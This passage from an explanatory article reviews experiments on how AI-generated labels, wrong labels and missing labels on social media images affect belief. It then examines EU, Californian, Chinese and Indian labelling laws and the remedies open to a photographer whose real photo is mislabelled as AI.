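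The balance could be better or worse on a real platform, where the four kinds of post are not equally common. If most AI pictures in news posts accompany false claims, distrusting posts with labelled pictures is often sensible. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. But people often spread misinformation by putting a false caption on a real photograph, and labels made this more effective.

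### When a third of the labels were wrong

In the third group, a third of the labels were on real photographs and a third of the AI pictures had no label. People still relied on the labels. They were more likely than the group that saw only correct labels to believe claims that came with AI pictures, whether those claims were true or false. This fits the idea that they took a missing label as a sign of truth.

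The wrong labels on real photographs had no clear effect. People who saw them were slightly less likely to believe true claims with real photographs than people in the correctly labelled group, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Only two of the six photographs had a wrong label, which diluted any effect on the average. Missing labels on AI pictures had a clear effect despite the same dilution, so a wrong label on a real photograph may change belief less than a missing label on an AI picture does. But the experiment was too small to show that wrong labels are harmless.

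It also measured only part of the possible harm. Participants judged whether the claim was true, but photographers such as Eric Paré worried that viewers would think they had faked their pictures. A viewer could believe that the Uyuni salt flats exist and still decide that Paré had never photographed them.

Readers were poor at noticing wrong labels. In the group that saw only correct labels, 49% thought some real photographs had been mislabelled as AI, compared with 53% in the group shown such errors. Being asked may have given readers the idea, but the small gap suggests that platforms cannot count on them to spot errors and ignore them. Even so, 76% of those who saw labels wanted them on real social media.

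Stronger warnings may do more damage when they are wrong. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Hameleers and Marquart in which malicious misinformation warnings could make authentic content less credible. Those warnings marked the content as false, which an AI label does not do.

### The pictures left without a label

If a platform labels only some AI pictures, readers may assume that the rest are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. For every post, participants rated whether the event in the picture had really happened.

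Both labels lowered belief in the pictures they were on by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations). Seeing labels also raised belief in the unlabelled pictures, but only by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, which was not. The experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differed.

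It matters which pictures gain, because believing a genuine photograph more is an improvement. Suppose, pessimistically, that unlabelled AI pictures get the full 0.019. If a platform labels a share c of its AI pictures, the gain from labelling equals the loss from the unlabelled ones when:

0.091c = 0.019(1 − c)

So c is about 17%. In Indicator's audit, platforms labelled about 33% of AI posts, so by this calculation labelling would still do more good than harm. The estimate is rough, because Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled half of the AI pictures, and the effect on the unlabelled ones may change with that share. It also leaves out real photographs with false captions, for which Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels did harm.

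Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that seeing labelled pictures had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI pictures. They attribute this to two reactions that cancelled out. The labelled pictures implied that unlabelled ones were authentic, but they also made people more suspicious in general. In the German study, Pawelczyk and colleagues also found no clear effect on unlabelled AI pictures, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

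*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling did make unlabelled content seem more authentic. One possible remedy is to label authentic content too. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to an earlier study of fact-checking warnings on headlines, in which adding "Verified" labels to some of the other headlines countered the effect. Instagram's "camera capture" label might work similarly, but could also make readers more suspicious of real photographs that do not qualify for it.

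### "AI-generated", "manipulated" and "misleading"

A label can describe how a picture was made or warn that it may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post, with or without a label, containing an AI picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

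In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False". The gap between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, labeling the picture as AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. In both experiments, the plain AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

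People also said that the plain AI label helped them somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although it described only how the picture was made. Every picture in the study was misleading, so any extra doubt counted as a success. The study therefore cannot show how much the same label would reduce belief in an accurate picture.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between the "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels, but their test does not really contradict the American one. The smaller text under their "Misleading" label also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so both groups learned about the AI. Their participants were Germans in 2025, who had probably seen more AI pictures than Americans had in 2023. Neither team tested Meta's vaguer "AI info" label.

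The German experiment itself included a doubtful label. One test picture was a photograph of the activist Greta Thunberg in which someone had changed the words on her sign. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the person may have used traditional photo editing, in which case the label "AI-generated" would have been misleading and "Misleading" would have been more accurate.

### Signing up for a newsletter

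Most of these experiments asked people what they believed or might do. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, then offered them the site's weekly newsletter. The article came with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI picture. Some readers also saw a line crediting the photographer and agency, or stating that the picture was AI-generated.

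| Picture | Readers who thought it was AI-made | Readers who asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, credited | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The differences in sign-ups could all be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to rule out average effects of more than about eight percentage points, but not smaller ones.

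The labels had surprisingly little effect on what readers believed. Nearly half thought the uncredited photograph was AI-made, and crediting it reduced that share by only four points, so even a correct photographer's credit can do little to protect a picture from suspicion. Only about half of those who saw the AI label said afterwards that the picture was AI-made. They had to answer from memory, with no "unsure" option, so many may have been guessing.

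Readers who believed the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that belief drives behaviour, but they did not assign those beliefs at random. People who distrust the news may be quicker to suspect that a photograph is AI-made and less interested in a newsletter. Readers also answered the question about AI after deciding on the newsletter, so the decision could have influenced the answer.

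To get around this, the researchers used the random assignment of pictures and labels to estimate the effect of belief. They found that thinking the picture was AI-made lowered people's opinion of the outlet, but the estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to be useful. The method assumes that the label affected opinions only by changing what people believed about the picture. That may be wrong, since some readers could have given the outlet credit for its honesty. The experiment also used only one article and one pair of pictures.

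### Believing it is AI and believing it is false

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Sanderson and colleagues found that AI labels made people think humans had been less involved in making a picture, whether or not AI had made it. So wrong labels misled people about where pictures came from, but the labels did not change how true the pictures seemed or whether people said they would engage with them.

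The two beliefs are hard to separate when a picture is the only evidence for an event. One of the German test pictures showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Anyone who learns that AI made it has good reason to doubt that he held the flag. By contrast, one of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' posts used an AI picture to illustrate the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the television series *Wednesday*. Learning that AI made that picture gives readers almost no reason to doubt the claim.

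This explains why labels affected belief so clearly in the German and American experiments, but it doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree. Höltervennhoff and colleagues and *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* both found that labels lowered belief in true claims, while Sanderson and colleagues found no effect on perceived truth. The choice of pictures or the wording of the questions might account for the difference. Testing this would require having the same people answer both questions about the same posts.

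Results for text vary even more. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that messages about public policy moved readers' views by nearly 10 percentage points. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label saying who had written the message believed the label, yet the labels made no significant difference to persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share. Knowing the source matters less for a policy argument, which readers can judge without it, than for a news photograph, which is persuasive largely because a camera recorded it.

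But labels can also affect how accurate factual text seems. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this in a probability sample of British adults, though the broader effects were limited. Wittenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels lowered trust in both true and false headlines, because readers assumed AI had produced the entire story. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested 433 people on science posts, and The Debrief reports that labels made false posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. If that result holds up, AI labels don't always make readers more sceptical.

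A label's effect also depends on how noticeable it is. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants about the labels before they began and put them in the corner of each picture. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study admitted missing a small banner under the pictures. In *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) showed 2,472 people in Canada an imitation Facebook feed and found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Only a full-screen label, which hid the content until the user dismissed it, significantly reduced exposure. A mistake with that kind of label would also do more harm, because it would hide a real photograph from people who kept scrolling.

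### Showing the history of a picture

Content Credentials could give readers more than a two-word label, but there is less evidence on how people use the extra information. Lockhart and Tessono describe a 2023 study in which Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a Twitter-like feed with clickable details about where pictures and videos came from. The details lowered trust in deceptive content, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that participants in the same study confused the credibility of the provenance information with that of the content.

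That confusion could lead readers to accept a staged photograph because its signature is valid, or to reject a genuine one because its record is damaged.

In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) built a feed where creators could add their source images and prompts, explain why they had used AI, and mark the altered parts of a picture. The marking resembles Microsoft's proposal to show readers which region changed. Fifteen creators each uploaded three pictures about the war with Iran, and 15 other people judged nine posts. The viewers used the extra information and became more aware of partial edits, but approving of a creator's disclosure did not consistently make them trust what the picture showed.

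More detailed labels may please people without changing what they do. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a study with 105 participants, found that detailed labels seemed more transparent but did not affect engagement. That is arguably the right response, since an honest account of how an image was edited does not prove that its caption is true. The study is too small to show whether viewers' judgments became more accurate.

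### A feed with known mistakes

Höltervennhoff and colleagues came closest to testing false AI verdicts, but they did not withdraw a wrong label and ask people again. Someone who sees a labelled photograph may never return to the post after the platform removes the label.

A better experiment would use a feed that people scroll through over several days, with realistic numbers of real and AI pictures and true and false captions. The researchers would separately set the share of real photographs wrongly labelled as AI and the share of AI pictures with no label. They could base the second figure on audits. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite one in which platforms labelled 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI markers, but only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified.

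The experiment would be expensive with realistic false positive rates because it would need many participants. If 1% of real photographs had a wrong label, only about one in nine people would see one in a survey with 12 real photographs, like Höltervennhoff and colleagues'. If a wrong label reduced belief in a true claim from 50% to 47%, detecting that drop reliably would take about 4,400 people in each group, with each person judging one such photograph. Experimenters can save money by making a third of the labels wrong, but people may treat a label that often fails differently from one that rarely does.

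For a few of the posts, participants should say separately whether AI made the picture, whether the event happened, whether the caption is true and whether they trust the person who posted it. Asking about every post would draw too much attention to the labels. The researchers should also tell some participants the labels' measured error rate, which would show whether stating it helps readers or gives them a reason to ignore labels they dislike. The researchers could then correct half of the wrong labels and ask about those pictures again a week later.

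## What the law requires of labels, and what remedy a wrong label has

Readers seldom notice a wrong label, so the person it harms usually has to get it corrected. The laws that now require AI labels offer that person little help, because legislators wrote them mainly to deal with unlabeled AI content. A photographer whose real picture is labeled as AI by mistake has to rely mostly on older or broader laws.

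### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that offer AI systems must mark the pictures, sound, video and text their systems produce so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Deployers, the Act's term for those who use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Systems on the market before August had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

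The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, do not treat a platform that only carries other people's posts as a deployer. So Article 50 does not require the AI labels that Instagram puts on photographers' pictures. The Digital Services Act, under which the Commission fined X, does list prominent marking of deceptive media among the steps very large platforms may take to reduce risks. Article 50 also does not require someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity to label it when posting it on social media.

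Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires marking and detection methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and sets no maximum error rate. But the European Commission defines reliability as the ability to tell a system's output from other content, so a company whose checking tool often flagged camera photographs as AI-generated would arguably be in breach. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

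Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). It generally requires them to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark and to provide a tool that checks for both. Companies must show "low error rates", but the code gives no number. It also says that forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI in unmarked content, are not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Companies that offer such a detector may restrict its results to verified experts, much as Young and colleagues recommended.

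Two of the code's rules would fix problems that have already misled people. Where feasible, a checking tool must show whether its result came from metadata, a watermark or forensic detection. Gemini's single reply may not make this clear. The tool must also let users download a digitally signed copy of the result, which would be much harder to fake than a screenshot and would include a hash of the file they checked.

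For visible labels, the code offers free icons reading "AI", "AI generated" and "AI modified". Icons with the extra word were clearer in user tests, but the code also permits "AI" alone. A deployer could therefore give a lightly altered picture and a fully synthetic one the same label, as Meta did in 2024.

### Edits that need no mark

The European Commission exempts many of the edits that caused trouble for photographers. The exempt edits include removing dust spots, reducing noise, correcting colour and filling in pixels to change a picture's proportions. Eric Paré's noise reduction would be exempt, and the widened photograph of a temple probably would be too. Removing or inserting people or objects needs a mark if it changes the picture's meaning.

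The Commission is stricter about news photographs. Removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor an edit to make a picture a deepfake, but the Commission warns that heavier background editing of news photos could affect whether people see them as authentic.

Under this exemption, the software company does not have to mark the edit. The company may still do so, and a platform may then use the mark to label the content.

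### California, China and India

Young and colleagues summarised California's AI Transparency Act as it stood in January 2026. Since August 2026, AI companies have had to put a hidden disclosure in their output and offer users a visible one. Large platforms must start reading and displaying provenance data in January 2027, and camera makers must give users the option of including it from 2028.

China's measures for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, require platforms to check files for hidden labels. If a platform finds no label but detects other traces of AI, it must tell viewers that the content is suspected of being AI-generated. A platform could therefore be following the law when it labels a real photograph as possibly AI-generated because its detector made a mistake.

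India's 2025 draft rules, which Young and colleagues also describe, would have required a label or identifier covering 10% of a picture's area. The final rules, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that figure but still require prominent labels.

| Law | Who has duties | Form of the label | Standard | Removal or forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI companies and professional users | Hidden mark; visible label on deepfakes and some text | Effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, if feasible | Code's signatories must forbid tampering with metadata in their terms |
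| California | AI companies; platforms from 2027; camera makers from 2028 | Hidden disclosure; optional visible one | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", if feasible | Platforms must retain provenance data, if feasible |
| China | AI services and platforms | Visible and hidden labels | No set error rate | Bans malicious removal, alteration and forgery |
| India | AI services and large social platforms | Prominent label and embedded identifier | Platforms must check uploaders' declarations | Services may not enable removal |

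China's measures come closest to addressing a false label, because they also forbid harming other people's lawful interests through improper labelling. This ban could cover someone who deliberately marks a rival's photograph as AI-made. It less clearly covers a platform's honest mistake, and the measures set no deadline for correcting one.

California's platform duty could lead to new labeling errors. It covers provenance data in any widely adopted format, which Young and colleagues warn may include unsigned metadata that anyone can edit. An attacker could add an unsigned AI tag to a real photograph, and the platform could then display it. The risk will depend largely on how strictly courts read another part of the law, which limits the display to data that "reliably indicates" where the content came from.

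Europe has a different gap. Anyone can download the EU's icon and paste it onto a real photograph. If they use ordinary editing software, they are not deployers of an AI system, so Article 50's fines would not apply to them. The code treats forged marks mainly as a security problem. It has companies test whether attackers can copy a mark or alter it to misrepresent where content came from, but it creates no penalty for the attacker.

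### Whether the law should wait for better methods

Regulators argue that people need to know about AI content now. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that Europeans have a right to know whether AI has made or altered what they see, especially when it can shape public debate. She added, "Transparency is how we protect trust" (statement reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling*, 2026). A voluntary system had also left most image generators without adequate watermarks.

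Young and colleagues want the law to promote methods that are ready for use and to raise its standards as research improves those methods. They object that some laws already require the impossible, since novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible ones.

Microsoft sells AI systems that must comply with these rules, so it has an interest in lighter ones. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, when asked, did not commit to adopting the study's recommendations across the company's products. In the same article, Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley who was not involved in the study, says that industry-wide adoption would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public, though governments and other skilled attackers could still do so.

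Farid's point is a good argument for requiring AI companies to mark their output, since even an imperfect mark helps identify AI content when people don't bother to remove it. The EU has also left room for the technology to improve. Its code delays until February 2027 some requirements for making different companies' detection tools work together, and lets companies replace today's methods with better ones.

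Microsoft's warning is more persuasive about what platforms show the public than about marks in files, because a label based on a bad signal can harm a photographer even though a watermark nobody reads does not. On that reasoning, California's display duty and China's "suspected" label need stricter accuracy standards than the duty to mark a file.

### Whether the Digital Services Act covers a label

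The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain certain decisions to the user they affect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this applies whenever a platform removes or restricts access to content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. An AI label doesn't remove a post or restrict access to it, and the platform may add one without accusing the user of breaking a rule. On this reading, the platform doesn't owe the photographer an explanation.

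There is some evidence for a broader reading. Platforms report their decisions to a public database, and the European Commission's technical guide to it, *API and Schema*, lists "Labelled content" as a type of visibility restriction alongside removal and demotion. This suggests that the Commission expects platforms to give reasons for at least some labels. But a database form cannot settle what the law means, and platforms must still choose either illegality or a breach of their terms as the ground for each decision, neither of which fits a purely informational label.

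The right to complain has a similar limit. Article 20 of the Act gives users at least six months to challenge a decision that removes their content or restricts its visibility. Complaining is free, and the platform must not decide the complaint by software alone. It must respond in a "timely" manner, but the Act sets no deadline. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, which normally has up to 90 days to decide, but its decision does not bind the platform.

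A photographer therefore has a much stronger claim if the platform also shows the post to fewer people. Under its new policy, Instagram does this to pictures it thinks should have an AI label. The reduced reach is worse for the photographer than a label alone, but it brings the decision clearly within the Act.

### Defamation and data protection

An "AI-generated" label on a news photographer's real photo is a factual claim that evidence can disprove, and it suggests that the photographer faked the image. That could support a defamation claim, though the rules differ between countries. A claim over an "AI info" label would be harder to win, because the platform can say that it only invited viewers to read more.

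In a similar dispute over a fact-check label, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe ruled in 2020 for the magazine Tichys Einblick, whose article had appeared on Facebook with a label calling its claims partly false. The fact-checkers objected mainly to an open letter that the article reported on, and the court found that readers could wrongly blame the article. A photographer could similarly argue that a label misleads people even if an AI tool did reduce the noise in the picture. But the court applied unfair competition law rather than defamation law, and a photographer might not count as Instagram's competitor.

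People can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to demand the correction of their inaccurate personal data, and an organisation normally has a month to respond. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A label that judges a named photographer's work might also be the photographer's personal data. The platform could reply that its label accurately records a tag it found in the file, and the dispute would then be about what the label means.

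### A news photograph labelled on the day of publication

Suppose a news photographer in Germany posts a picture of a flooded street on Instagram at 9 a.m. She has used AI only to reduce noise. Instagram wrongly decides that the picture needs an AI label and stops recommending it to people who do not follow her.

The AI Act does not require her to label the photograph, since noise reduction does not make it a deepfake. It also gives her no way to make Instagram remove its label. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of Article 50 can complain to the national authority, but Instagram has not necessarily breached it by wrongly labelling a real photograph as AI-generated. The code tells its signatories to fix reported labelling errors "without undue delay". But Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that rule for deployers labelling their own AI content, and it covers only errors that breach Article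 50, which does not forbid labels on real photographs.

Her best claim is under the Digital Services Act, which requires Instagram to give her a statement of reasons because it has restricted the post for breaking its terms. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about Instagram that such a statement must include enough facts for the user to understand the decision. She would learn very little from "We detected AI". If Instagram named the noise-reduction program or the tag that triggered the decision, she could send the original file and show that the edit was minor.

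| What she can do | What she might get | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Instagram for a review | Recommendations restored | Perhaps a few days |
| Go to an independent dispute body | A non-binding decision | Normally up to 90 days |
| Ask for a data-protection correction | A corrected record, if the label counts as her personal data | Normally a month for a response |
| Seek an interim court order | A binding order | Possibly days, with legal costs |

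None of these routes guarantees a correction while the flood is still in the news. She can also seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Digital Services Act, but an honest mistake about a photograph is not necessarily a breach. Orion Newby likewise won his case against Adelphi because of its procedure, and the court did not rule on whether the detector was wrong.

If a news photographer gives in and declares that AI made her picture, the false label becomes her own statement, and she will find it hard to complain about it later. A legal deadline would help her more than another general duty to be accurate. The law could, for example, require platforms to lift the restriction on a picture within a few hours of receiving the original file from a news photographer, and to reimpose the restriction if the file turned out to be fake. Forgers would try to exploit this rule, so it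 would probably have to cover only accounts whose owners the platform had already identified.
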